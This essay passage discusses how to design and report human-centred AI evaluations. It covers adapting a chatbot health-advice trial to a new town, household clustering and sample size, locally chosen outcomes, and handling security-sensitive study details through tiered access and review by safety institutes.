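Some researchers doubt that a uniform procedure suits human-centred tests. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, argue that human-centred goals "tend to resist universal solutions". People disagree about what counts as harm, and general guidelines can miss the details of real use. They want users and other affected people to take part throughout a system's design and evaluation, but a standard protocol that fixes every question in advance leaves those people little to decide.

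NIST also accepts that tests must differ. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 6 October, notes that evaluation methods vary considerably between fields and that evaluators tailor many parts of them to the application.

One reply is that teams can keep the procedure and reporting the same while changing the scenarios and participants. ARIA works partly this way. NIST designed its stand-in scenarios as a reusable test environment, and its "test packets" limit what an application may do in each scenario. Testers choose their own words within those limits. In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas likewise propose a set of activities, including field testing and red teaming, for use wherever an organisation deploys its system.

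If another team repeated the paracetamol trial in a town where families share phones and most people get advice from a local medicine seller, it could keep random assignment, advance registration and the reporting list. It could also replace the packets with local products, translate the scenarios and let the control group ask the seller. All of this fits the reply well.

If one member of a household has the chatbot, the others can use it too, so the team should assign everyone in a household to the same study condition. People in the same household tend to make similar choices, so each person adds less information. With three participants per household and a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, the team would need 960 people to match the precision of 600 independent participants.

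The original outcome may also not suit the town, where residents might worry less about paracetamol than about antibiotics sold without a prescription. A second team that kept only the original outcome could report a successful replication while missing the local danger. The team could keep the paracetamol measure for comparison and add an outcome chosen with residents, registering both before the trial.

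The reply therefore holds for recording what a team did and for protecting the comparison between groups, but only partly for the design, and not for deciding which harm to study. Even with a shared core, a difference in results between the two towns would have several possible causes. Repeating the study would test whether the chatbot helps in both towns, but it couldn't show why it helped more in one.

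### Methods that teams can't publish

Local context is a problem for some studies, and security is a serious problem for trials about weapons or cyberattacks. A full description of the task could help an attacker, and transcripts could contain working instructions. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal for advisory boards to judge which details are dangerous, and for tiered access, in which the public would see a summary and approved researchers would see more.

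McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Vaccaro and colleagues want these institutes to review and store study plans before researchers collect data. The institutes could then detect later changes without making the method public.

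These arrangements let an outsider verify a study, but few people could repeat it. A university team without clearance would have to trust the institute, which might depend on the developer for access to the model. Companies could also cite security to withhold details that are merely embarrassing. Even for a study of weapons, much of a minimum reporting list should be safe to publish, including the number of participants, the hours they had, their training and the dropout rate.

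Secrecy could also bias the public evidence. If teams usually publish when AI makes little difference and withhold results when it helps a lot, the published studies will make the risk look smaller than it is. Tiered access doesn't correct this bias for readers who can see only the public tier. If the institutes published the number of studies registered and completed each year, outsiders would at least know how many results were missing.
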